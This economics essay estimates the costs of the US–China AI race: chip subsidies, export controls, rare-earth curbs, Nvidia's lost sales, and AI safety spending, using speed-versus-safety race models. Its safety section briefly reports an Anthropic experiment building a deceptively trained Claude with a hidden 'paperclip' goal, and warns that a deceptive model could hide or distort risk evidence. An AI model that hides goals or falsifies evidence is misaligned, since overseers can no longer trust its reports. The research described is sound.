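Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025) estimate in *Industrial Policy in China*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, that China's support for favoured sectors costs the equivalent of about 4 percent of GDP a year. They used the accounts of listed companies and the land registry to add up cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land. Using an economic model, they also estimate that these policies, along with trade and regulatory barriers, lower productivity by about 1.2 percent by moving workers and capital to less productive uses. Productivity here means the output that the country gets from given amounts of labour and capital.

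China's GDP was about 140 trillion yuan in 2025, so the support would be worth about 5.6 trillion yuan a year and the lost output about 1.7 trillion yuan, or $250 billion. The lost output is the better measure of waste because the support is largely a transfer.

Both figures cover every favoured sector, and chips are only a small part of the total. Even if the Big Fund had spent all the money from its third phase in one year, that would have equalled only about 6 percent of that year's support. If chips caused a twentieth of the productivity loss (a share assumed only for illustration), they would cost China about $12.5 billion a year.

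### How much the rivalry caused

China wanted its own chip industry long before the AI boom. It set up the Big Fund in 2014, and half of the fund's money came in its first two phases, before the boom. American export controls have since given Beijing more reason to seek self-sufficiency.

The fund's growth provides a rough estimate of how much the rivalry might have added. The second phase was 47 percent larger than the first. If the third had grown at the same rate, it would have raised 300 billion yuan instead of 344 billion, an excess of 44 billion yuan, or 6 percent of the fund's total. But relations with Washington had already deteriorated by 2019, so the rivalry may have enlarged the second phase too. If the second and third phases had only matched the first, the excess would be 271 billion yuan, or 39 percent. Both comparisons are illustrative, and either figure would overstate the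 waste because the fund owns shares in working companies.

The United States also had reasons to subsidize chipmaking that have little to do with AI. Its share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2020, and a chip shortage that began in late 2020 hit carmakers badly. Two-thirds of the $389 million that the Commerce Department announced in October would go to companies developing fusion power.

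Governments that are not serious contenders in a race between superpowers also spend heavily on chips. Business Standard's *With $20 bn semiconductor push in the works* cites estimates by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Kearney of about $47 billion in support from the European Union, $27 billion from Japan and $23 billion from South Korea, compared with $94.9 billion from China and $52 billion from the United States. Chip subsidies have risen relative to revenue in most regions since at least 2020, according to the OECD's *Recent trends in semiconductor subsidies*. Some of these governments may be reacting to the US–China rivalry, but many would probably subsidise chips without it.

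Subsidies meant to reduce dependence on Taiwan are harder to classify. American officials would worry about that dependence even if AI did not exist, because an earthquake could stop chip production there. But they also fear a Chinese attack, so some of the spending comes from the wider rivalry. An agreement to limit frontier models would not remove the danger of an attack and would probably save little of this money.

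### What a second supplier is worth

Varas and colleagues estimated that losing all of Taiwan's contract chipmaking for a year would cost electronics companies $490 billion in sales. Permanently replacing the lost capacity would take at least three years and $350 billion, so fabs elsewhere serve as insurance against such a loss.

The study projected that 19 fabs would be built in the United States over ten years with $50 billion of incentives, about twice as many as without them. If each of the roughly ten additional fabs used $5 billion more in resources than an Asian one, this insurance against losing Taiwan's production would cost about $5 billion a year. It would break even if Taiwan had a 5 percent annual chance of losing a full year's production and the new fabs could prevent a fifth of the lost sales. With a 1 percent chance, the benefit would be only about $1 billion a year. Lost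 sales could overstate the harm, since customers may only delay a purchase, or understate it, since a shortage could also stop production in other industries.

American fabs could provide this insurance without a separate Chinese industry. Chinese fabs provide insurance mostly to China, which could keep its factories running if foreign suppliers cut it off. Other countries would benefit only if China kept exporting during a crisis.

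A second supplier can also lower prices. Suppose a company sells 10 million chips a year at $400 each, and each costs $100 to make. A new rival with the same costs drives the price down to $300, and customers buy 12 million. Existing customers save $1 billion, but the sellers lose the same amount, so the economy gains only from the extra 2 million chips. If their buyers value them at $350 on average, the gain is $500 million a year, which could repay a moderate subsidy. If the rival's chips cost $300 each to make, supplying half the market with them would add $1.2 billion a year to production costs, more than the gain.

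### Whether customers want Chinese chips

Subsidised fabs waste less if customers use their chips, and Chinese companies now buy domestic chips on a large scale. Domestic demand helped make SMIC the world's third-largest contract chipmaker, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tăng gấp 5 lần sản lượng chip tiên tiến*. In 2025, CXMT was the fourth-largest maker of DRAM, a common type of memory chip.

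The evidence for advanced AI chips is less direct. VnEconomy reports that China plans to raise output of its most advanced wafers from under 20,000 a month to 100,000 within one or two years. The state would help allocate them, and Huawei would receive the most. But Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that about 30 percent of the chips SMIC made with one advanced process worked. At that rate, a company has to make more than three chips for each one it can sell.

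Domestic chips also have not replaced imports, since the volume of China's chip imports was still rising in 2026. Government rules create some of the demand for Chinese products by requiring companies that build or expand fabs to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. Sales under such rules show that a product works well enough to use, but not that it is worth what it cost to make. Stronger evidence would be Chinese cloud companies continuing to choose Huawei's chips when they could freely buy Nvidia's.

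## Export controls and divided supply chains

When a Chinese company cannot buy an American chip, both countries lose even if nobody builds a factory to make a substitute. The buyer loses whatever the chip would have earned above its price, and the seller loses the profit on the sale. Exporters also spend money on compliance, programmers rewrite software for different chips, and engineers in each country learn less from the other's products. These losses exclude the extra cost of Chinese substitutes that subsidies already cover.

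### Chip controls from 2022 to late 2026

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls. The aim was to stop China from using the chips to modernise its military. A year later, officials extended the controls to weaker chips, more chipmaking tools and more countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes.

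Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for China, such as the H20. In April 2025, the US government required a licence for that chip too. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. Exports of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and an American laboratory must test each shipment. Because the chips pass through the United States, Nvidia also pays a 25 percent tariff on them.

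Beijing was reluctant to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chip. By May 2026, Washington had cleared about ten of them to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* (2026) gives two reported reasons for Beijing's reluctance: it wants companies to use Chinese chips, and it worries that chips passing through the United States could contain hidden vulnerabilities. Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

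That same week, the Commerce Department extended its controls from selling chips to renting them out. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. They also need one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold is the computing power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)).

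### China's controls on rare earths and other minerals

Rare earths are 17 elements that manufacturers use in small amounts in cars, aircraft and weapons. In 2024, China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths and refined 91 percent of them, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Beijing has used its dominant position in these and several other minerals to respond to American restrictions.

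| Announced | Chinese restriction | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them | Not part of the suspension |
| October 2025 | Licences for more materials, and for foreign goods with over 0.1% Chinese rare-earth content | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

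The April controls did the most visible damage. *US gets rare earth reprieve from China, but not rollback* (Jackson, 2025) reports that within weeks the controls caused shortages and carmakers paused production at some plants. The loss from a missing part can be much larger than the part's price. If a company can't finish a car that sells for $40,000 and costs $36,000 to make because it lacks a $50 magnet, it loses $4,000, or less if the customer is willing to wait.

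Only some of these controls were responses to American chip policy. Beijing imposed the December 2024 ban in retaliation for wider chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It introduced the April 2025 licences during a tariff dispute, as Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (2025) notes, so the AI rivalry probably explains little of the damage to carmakers. The October measures followed an American rule that extended export blacklists to companies at least half-owned by a blacklisted firm. The two governments suspended the rule and the October measures together after Trump and Xi met in South Korea (News Ghana's *China Suspends Rare Earth Export Controls After Trump Xi Summit*).

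An export control still imposes some costs while it is suspended. The latest extensions of the suspensions last only about two months, so a company that depends on Chinese magnets has reason to stockpile them or pay more to buy from another supplier.

### What happened to American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines how American suppliers fared when the US government put their Chinese customers on export-control lists. Its share-price analysis covers 250 such events from 2010 to 2022, involving 156 suppliers. For most other outcomes, it compares affected suppliers with similar-sized exporters to China in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after.

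| Outcome for affected suppliers | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Share price, within 20 trading days | −2.5%, or $857 million for the average firm |
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by 25% of its average |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Relationships ended with Chinese customers not on the lists | +50% to +75% |
| New relationships with Chinese customers | −60% to −68% |

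The suppliers did not make up for these losses by finding customers at home or in allied countries. They also gave up more Chinese business than the law required, perhaps because they feared further controls or worried that an unlisted customer would resell to a listed one.

The fall in share prices cut the combined market value of all 156 suppliers by $130 billion. This loss reflects lower expected profits over all future years, so it should not be added to annual costs. If investors require a return of 8 percent, it is equivalent to losing about $10 billion of profit every year.

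The two countries' combined loss was smaller than the American loss alone, because Chinese companies on the US export control list formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, whose profits offset some of the American loss. Existing suppliers outside the United States also earned more revenue. For several years, ASML sold Chinese firms chipmaking machines similar to technology that American companies could no longer supply.

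The study is also weak evidence about AI in particular. Its share-price and accounting data end in 2022, so they capture little of the effect of the AI chip controls that began that October. Washington also listed many of the companies for reasons other than AI. It listed Huawei for breaking sanctions on Iran, and the chipmaker Jinhua around the time that prosecutors accused it of stealing trade secrets.

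### Nvidia's lost sales

*Segment Information* (2026), part of Nvidia's annual accounts, gives the company's revenue from customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong. The figures cover all products, and customers may have used some of the chips outside China.

| Year to late January | Revenue from China-based customers | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | 20% |
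| 2025 | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | 9% |

Nvidia's Chinese revenue doubled in the year to January 2025, despite the export controls. The following year it fell by 21 percent, while revenue from the rest of the world rose by 86 percent. If Chinese revenue had grown as fast as the rest, it would have reached $46.6 billion, $27 billion more than the actual figure. This estimate is only illustrative, because Nvidia might not have been able to make that many extra chips.

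The H20 is a more direct example of the waste a sudden control can cause. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of these chips in the quarter before Washington imposed the licence requirement. It then could not ship another $2.5 billion and took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and orders already placed with suppliers (Nvidia, 2025). It could not easily sell the chips elsewhere because it had designed them for China. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* reports that licences granted that August led to only about $60 million of sales. The charge is probably larger than the value of the resources wasted, because some of it may cover payments to suppliers for parts they never had to make.

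Blocked sales may cost a chipmaker less if other customers want the chips. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the next year. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rule would have no effect on total revenue because so many customers were already waiting (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). If she is right, the rule mostly changes who gets the chips.

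The loss from blocking chip sales to China depends heavily on whether Nvidia sells the chips elsewhere or never makes them. Suppose Chinese companies would buy $50 billion of American AI chips a year, which is what Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated China's AI market would be worth in 2026. Suppose also that they value each $100 of chips at $110, and that the chips cost $25 to make, in line with Nvidia's 75 percent gross margin. If Nvidia sells the chips to other buyers who value them at $100, the loss is $10 per $100 of sales, or $5 billion a year. If Nvidia never makes them, the loss is $85 per $100, or $42.5 billion a year, minus any net benefit from Chinese substitutes.

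The lower figure fits late 2026 better, because chips are scarce. The higher one becomes more relevant over time, since Nvidia can expand production to meet the demand it expects. It raised its supply commitments from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter (Nvidia, 2026). If it permanently gives up on selling to China, it will presumably order less than it otherwise would.

Lost sales can also reduce the money available for research, but Nvidia shows no sign of this. Its accounts imply that its research spending rose from about $12.9 billion to $18.6 billion in the year its Chinese revenue fell. The danger is probably greater for smaller suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues found that affected suppliers' cash flow fell by a fifth of its average, but they found no significant cut in capital spending, which suggests that most suppliers did not abandon their long-term plans.

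The H200 tariff is mostly a transfer from Nvidia's shareholders to the US Treasury. Nvidia says it has been unable to pass any of the tariff on to customers. If customs officials valued all $2.4 billion of the October quarter's Hopper sales at their sale price, the tariff would come to $600 million.

Idle chips are a real loss because they lose value before anyone uses them. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, and if they lost a third of that value in a year, each month in storage would cost $500 million. But $18 billion is more than five times the licensed sales to China that Nvidia reported for the two quarters to October, so either Nvidia still owned most of the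 chips or the 600,000 figure is too high.

### Compliance and incompatible standards

Official estimates of compliance costs cover very little of the work. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its January 2026 rule to bring 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork. Those hours exclude the work of routing chips through an American laboratory and investigating the customers of a Chinese data centre.

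The November rule requires far more investigation by suppliers, who must find out whether a foreign data centre's customers have Chinese owners, even indirect ones. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if the data centre will not provide this information, officials will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Data centres that already rent more than the permitted amount of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Companies must also plan for legal uncertainty, because the agency had previously advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

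Evading export controls uses up resources on both sides. Before Washington suspended its rule on half-owned companies, a trade lawyer predicted that firms would restructure to escape it and that "the game of whack-a-mole will continue" (The Sun (Malaysia)'s *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*). The restructuring produces nothing useful, and officials and exporters must then spend more time tracing the new owners.

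Separate chip industries can also produce incompatible technical standards. Developers have written much of their AI software for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to Huawei's takes work. In late 2025, Chinese regulators considered making companies buy Chinese AI chips as a condition of importing H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. A company using both would have to maintain software for both. If it employed 500 engineers at $200,000 a year each and they spent a tenth of their time on this, it would spend $10 million a year on compatibility. But American companies also design rival AI chips that need their own software, so the US–China rivalry causes only part of such costs.

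### Economy-wide models of decoupling

*Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, a 2021 IMF paper by Cerdeiro and colleagues, models a much larger breakdown in technology trade, in which the leading technology-producing countries largely stop trading high-tech goods with each other and other countries may have to choose a side. It estimates that many economies would lose about 5 percent of GDP through lost trade, the movement of workers and capital into less productive industries, and the slower spread of foreign knowledge.

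In a 2022 working paper for the World Trade Organization, Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers modeled a world divided into a Western and an Eastern bloc, with trade between them prohibitively expensive. Companies in the model learn from the goods they import, so losing access to advanced suppliers also slows a country's productivity growth. Some regions lose more than 10 percent of their welfare, a measure of real income, and poorer regions lose the most because they had the most to learn. The losses are much smaller when the model leaves out this learning.

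Neither model estimates the cost of AI chip controls. The United States and China have a combined GDP of roughly $50 trillion, so a 5 percent loss would be $2.5 trillion a year, more than two and a half times the $940 billion that their largest technology companies were expected to invest in 2026. For losses to be that large, the split would have to affect phones, cars, machinery and most other advanced goods. The lost chip sales in the example above equal 0.01 to 0.09 percent of the two countries' combined GDP. That range excludes slower learning and any other losses to Chinese companies' customers.

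Effects on the spread of ideas could make the true cost considerably higher, but AI does not fit the Góes and Bekkers mechanism well because researchers can learn from a published model or paper without importing a chip. American controls have also encouraged Chinese innovation, according to research by Han, Jiang and Mei that Crosignani and colleagues cite. Some of that work would have repeated what foreign engineers already knew, so more innovation in China does not necessarily mean faster progress overall.

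### Which controls would survive mutual restraint

An agreement to limit frontier models would remove only the controls that exist to win or slow the AI race. Many controls also serve other purposes. According to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), the American rules of 2022 were about military modernisation, and the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule also cited cyberattacks and human-rights violations. Washington never enforced the Diffusion Rule and has now withdrawn it. The last column of the table is a judgement, since no government has said what it would give up.

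| Restriction | Main purpose | Likely effect of mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Listings for sanctions breaches, theft or weapons work | Punishment and security | Little or none |
| American limits on AI chips | Military security and the lead in AI | Looser for ordinary commercial use |
| American limits on renting chips abroad | Stopping companies from avoiding the chip limits | Could become a reporting rule |
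| Chinese limits on H200 imports | Self-sufficiency and fear of hidden vulnerabilities | Small at first |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | Retaliation for chip controls | Could end if chip controls eased |
| Chinese rare-earth licences of April 2025 | Bargaining power in trade | Little or none |

The H200 episode suggests that trade would return slowly even if Washington relaxed its controls. Nvidia supplied about 95 percent of China's advanced chip market before the controls tightened, but when Washington later allowed some H200 sales, Beijing held them back. Chinese officials had seen that Washington could cut off supply, and a promise of restraint on frontier models would not prevent a future president from doing so again. Some of the losses would therefore outlast the race, at least until Chinese companies trusted that supplies would continue.

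Controls could also help an agreement work. A government planning a secret training run needs many advanced chips, so a record of where they go makes a hidden buildup harder. The January rule already requires exporters to identify certain remote users, including Chinese ones. Under an agreement, Washington could allow larger sales in return for such information. This would recover much of the lost trade, though some of the compliance cost would remain. But American licences record only chips made with American technology, so if controls drive China to make its own, Washington will know less about how much computing power China has.

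### The argument that the costs are worth paying

Supporters of controls can accept these losses and still argue that the losses are small compared with the value of the lead that controls protect. The New York Fed figure implies lost profits of $10 billion a year, little more than 1 percent of what the largest American technology companies were expected to invest in 2026. If, for illustration, losing the lead would cost the United States $1 trillion, controls would need to reduce the chance of losing it by only one percentage point each year to make up for the $10 billion. Crosignani and colleagues also cite a model by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman in which comprehensive restrictions on semiconductors could make the country imposing them better off.

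Huang argues the opposite, that controls encourage Chinese competitors and shut American companies out of the market (Fortune, 2025). He has an obvious commercial interest, but Beijing's reluctance to approve the H200 is consistent with his argument. If he is right, the controls cost more and protect the American lead less each year as Chinese chips improve. If China would have kept to limits on frontier models, that lead is also worth much less than the $1 trillion example assumes.

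## Researchers and computing power drawn away from safety

A race can also make AI more dangerous by drawing people and chips away from safety work, which aims to make AI systems reliable, controllable and understood. Some safety researchers study the numbers inside a model to learn how it reaches its answers. Others test whether it would deceive the people who run it or help someone build a weapon. Capability work makes models better at the tasks people give them. Safety and capability work both need skilled researchers and a lot of computing power, and they compete for managers' attention and for the time between finishing a model and releasing it.

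Rendall and colleagues warn that a race between the United States and China would divert time and resources from safety research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it. The size of that loss depends on how the researchers and chips would have been used without the rivalry.

### Why more rivals mean less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of disaster rises.

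An example much simpler than their model shows why. Suppose that N equal firms compete, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's total effort on speed. If the winner put a share *a* of its resources into speed, the chance of disaster is *a*/2. Winning safely is worth 100 to the winner, and a disaster costs every firm 100, whoever causes it. If each rival puts a share *b* into speed, a firm can expect to gain

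100 × [a(1 − a) − (N − 1)b²/2] / [a + (N − 1)b].

Each firm chooses *a* to maximize this. Identical firms end up choosing the same share, 2(N − 1)/(3N − 1).

| Number of firms | Share of resources put into speed | Chance of disaster | Expected gain per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 20% | +20 |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 57% | 29% | −14 |
| 8 | 61% | 30% | −22 |

A firm that works 10 percent faster improves its chance of winning by about 5 percent with one rival and by about 8 percent with four. The extra speed makes its own system more dangerous by the same amount in both cases, so a firm with more rivals has more reason to choose speed.

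With five firms, each expects to lose 14, and all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that dropped out would have no chance of winning and would still face a 27 percent chance of disaster from the other four, an expected loss of 27. As Dziuda puts it in a UChicago Harris article (2026), such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors call the number of firms at which the expected value turns negative the critical market size, which is three in this example.

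In their model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk when there are few firms and raises it when there are many. Impatience produces the same reversal in the example. Suppose that waiting for AGI halves the present value of everything that follows. Two firms then put 46 percent of their resources into speed, and five firms put in 53 percent. If extra resources make the wait negligible, the two firms' share falls to 40 percent, because each expects to gain and no longer needs to hurry to gain sooner. The five firms' share rises to 57 percent, because each expects to lose and no longer benefits from delaying the loss. This is only a loose guide to export controls, which reduce the resources of Chinese developers alone, but it shows that depriving developers of chips doesn't always make AI safer.

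The example also suggests that removing Chinese competitors would change little. If three of the eight firms were Chinese and left the race, the other five would still put 57 percent into speed, down from 61 percent. The rivalry between the two states could matter more by making victory more valuable. If it doubled the value of winning, five firms would put 70 percent into speed instead of 57. But the evidence on data-centre investment best fits a 5 percent increase in that value, which would raise the share only to 58 percent.

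These results depend on each firm being able to make its own system safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the risk affects every rival's payoff in the same way. The risk therefore cancels out of each rival's decision about when to act, so even the risk of an enormous catastrophe deters no one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, each firm's own speed affects the danger, so a high enough risk makes both firms slow down.

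Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety. In the baseline, capability research gets 50 percent, safety gets an assumed 5 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. When every company's safety share is raised to 25 percent without a limit on capability research, the companies put all the rest into that research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. If a common limit on capability research is also imposed, the chance falls to 4 percent.

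The numbers are illustrative, and the 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model probably also overstates the companies' response, because companies in the model earn nothing from serving customers, whereas a real company could not turn all its customers away. But the result is relevant to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

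### How much safety work there is

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 or so worked on AI policy, advocacy and related research. These figures are probably too low, because they cover only organisations that focus on AI safety or contribute heavily to it, and miss many Chinese institutes. Companies disclose little about their safety teams. Of the five that answered a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number. It has more than ten technical staff working on safety, mostly on immediate problems such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions.

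The index also counts companies' research papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or from models with the wrong goals, but excludes work on factual errors. From 2023 to May 2026, Anthropic published 46 such papers, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba 4. DeepSeek and Z.ai published none, so Chinese companies produced about 3 percent of the total. That share understates China's contribution, because the index leaves out universities and state-backed institutes.

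The nine companies in the index published 40 of these papers in 2024 and 41 in 2025, while capital spending by the largest American data-centre companies rose by 73 percent. Safety research, at least as measured by papers, therefore didn't shrink, but it grew more slowly than spending. The nine companies published another 24 papers in the first five months of 2026.

The trend in conference papers is more encouraging. Safety research rose from 0.3 percent of the papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract, counting work on interpreting models, training them to behave as intended and defending them against attacks as safety research. Some of the increase may reflect growing secrecy, because AI companies publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable.

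The same secrecy affects Finke's *How much of AI labs research is safety*, which used a language model to classify company blog posts and papers by title. It found that the share devoted to safety was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. But a reader pointed out that it had missed a separate Anthropic blog for safety research, so the decline may not be real.

Figures for computing power are more useful, but only one company's are available. Anthropic said that in a sample week in July 2026, 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic itself decided which work counted as safety, and the article does not define the term. The draft prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing did not disclose how much it spends on safety research.

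Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Assuming half of that went to research and development, the 6 percent share would be roughly $300 million a quarter, or $1.2 billion a year.

Companies give much less to outside researchers. The Future of Life Institute lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5–15 million a year. It also lists a $7.5 million contribution from OpenAI to a British-led fund for research on keeping AI under human control. The foundation that grew out of OpenAI's non-profit arm has promised at least $1 billion within a year, but that money also covers health research.

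### Jones's estimate of what society should spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) bases its answer on the value of the lives at risk. US government agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

How much of that to spend depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's model, the best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

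s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v,

where η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 percent more, δ is the risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of yearly consumption. Jones starts with values he considers cautious, an η of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a v of 180. Multiplying them gives 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 percent of GDP.

His full calculation accounts for changes in η as spending grows. In the baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The table shows the best level of yearly spending in the baseline and when one assumption changes.

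| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk, not half | 5.9% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with risks from 0 to 2 percent, widely varying his other main assumptions. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP was justified in 65 percent of the simulations, and the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In 33 percent, the best amount was zero, mostly because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. These results depend on Jones's assumptions and are not measured probabilities. No one has measured how much risk an extra billion dollars removes, and if spending were only a fifth as effective as in his baseline, the best amount would be zero.

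One percent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year. Even if all AI developers together spent $5 billion on safety, which is only a guess, that would be one-sixtieth as much. The field could not absorb $300 billion quickly, since that would be $500 million for each of the 600 technical researchers. Most of the money would have to go to other things, such as computing power, security or delay. Jones compares spending on this scale to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly by reducing economic activity rather than by buying more research.

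A company would spend too little on safety even if it had no rivals at home or abroad, because it bears only a small part of the harm that a disaster would do to everyone else. The race with China therefore explains at most part of the gap between $5 billion and $300 billion.

### Would the researchers have worked on safety otherwise?

Most people who build frontier models would probably not become safety researchers if the race ended. Many would work on AI products, other software or finance. But the safety field is so small that a few recruits would make a big difference. If an agreement led 10,000 capability researchers to change jobs and 2 percent of them moved into safety, those 200 people would enlarge the technical safety workforce by a third. They would not all be useful immediately, because the field already has too few experienced people to supervise newcomers.

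The race also funds safety work. Investors gave Anthropic and OpenAI money to build frontier models, and both companies spend some of it on safety teams and on training outside researchers. Companies also have a commercial reason to fix models that leak customers' data or follow a stranger's instructions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that fierce competition will encourage considerable investment in preventing many types of accident. It does not predict the same for catastrophic risks, and cites reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

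Some safety research also needs advanced models. Vox's 2023 article *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes an Anthropic project to build a deceptive version of its model Claude. The model was meant to appear helpful while secretly trying to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Researchers wanted to test whether standard training would remove the deception, which required a model capable of hiding a goal.

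That argument supports having advanced models to study, but it doesn't justify building the next one as fast as possible. If both countries held back, researchers could spend longer studying the models that already exist. Anthropic itself writes in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it might prefer slower progress but has to prepare for what it expects to happen.

The clearest evidence that competition harms safety is about the time companies allow for it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. In its first safety framework, Google DeepMind said it would put development or deployment on hold. In the second, it said only that it might, and the latest versions contain no such commitment.

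Companies still accept some delays. Anthropic postponed training a powerful model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so an agreement that bound every frontier developer could relieve much more of this competitive pressure than better relations with China alone.

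### When AI does the research

Computing power may soon limit safety research more than the number of researchers does. Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If a company can assign thousands of copies of a model to a research problem, how it divides its chips matters more than how many safety researchers it hires.

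At Anthropic, safety received 12 percent of the computing power for AI-driven research in the July sample week, twice its share of all research computing. By the company's own classification, then, automation had not put safety research at a disadvantage. But Anthropic presents itself as unusually committed to safety, so its rivals may well devote a smaller share to it.

People would still have to check safety work done by AI. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic expects AI systems to do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments, and that a deceptive model could hide or distort the evidence. Human judgement could therefore remain scarce even when AI does most of the work.

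Safety research can grow even as its share of computing power falls. Suppose a company under mutual restraint would use 100 units of computing power for research, 10 of them for safety. If a race doubles the total to 200 but cuts safety's share to 6 percent, safety gets 12 units, while capability research grows from 90 units to 188. If more capable models need more safety work, the company could end up further behind on safety despite doing more safety research.

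An agreement to limit frontier training would free chips immediately, but companies could rent most of them to customers. For example, if a company used 94 units of computing power for capability research and 6 for safety, an agreement that halved the capability research would free 47 units. Giving safety only a tenth of those would increase its computing power by 78 percent. If the company rented all 47 to customers, safety would have no more computing power than before, though researchers would have more time to study each model before a stronger one replaced it.

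## What the resources would otherwise have been used for

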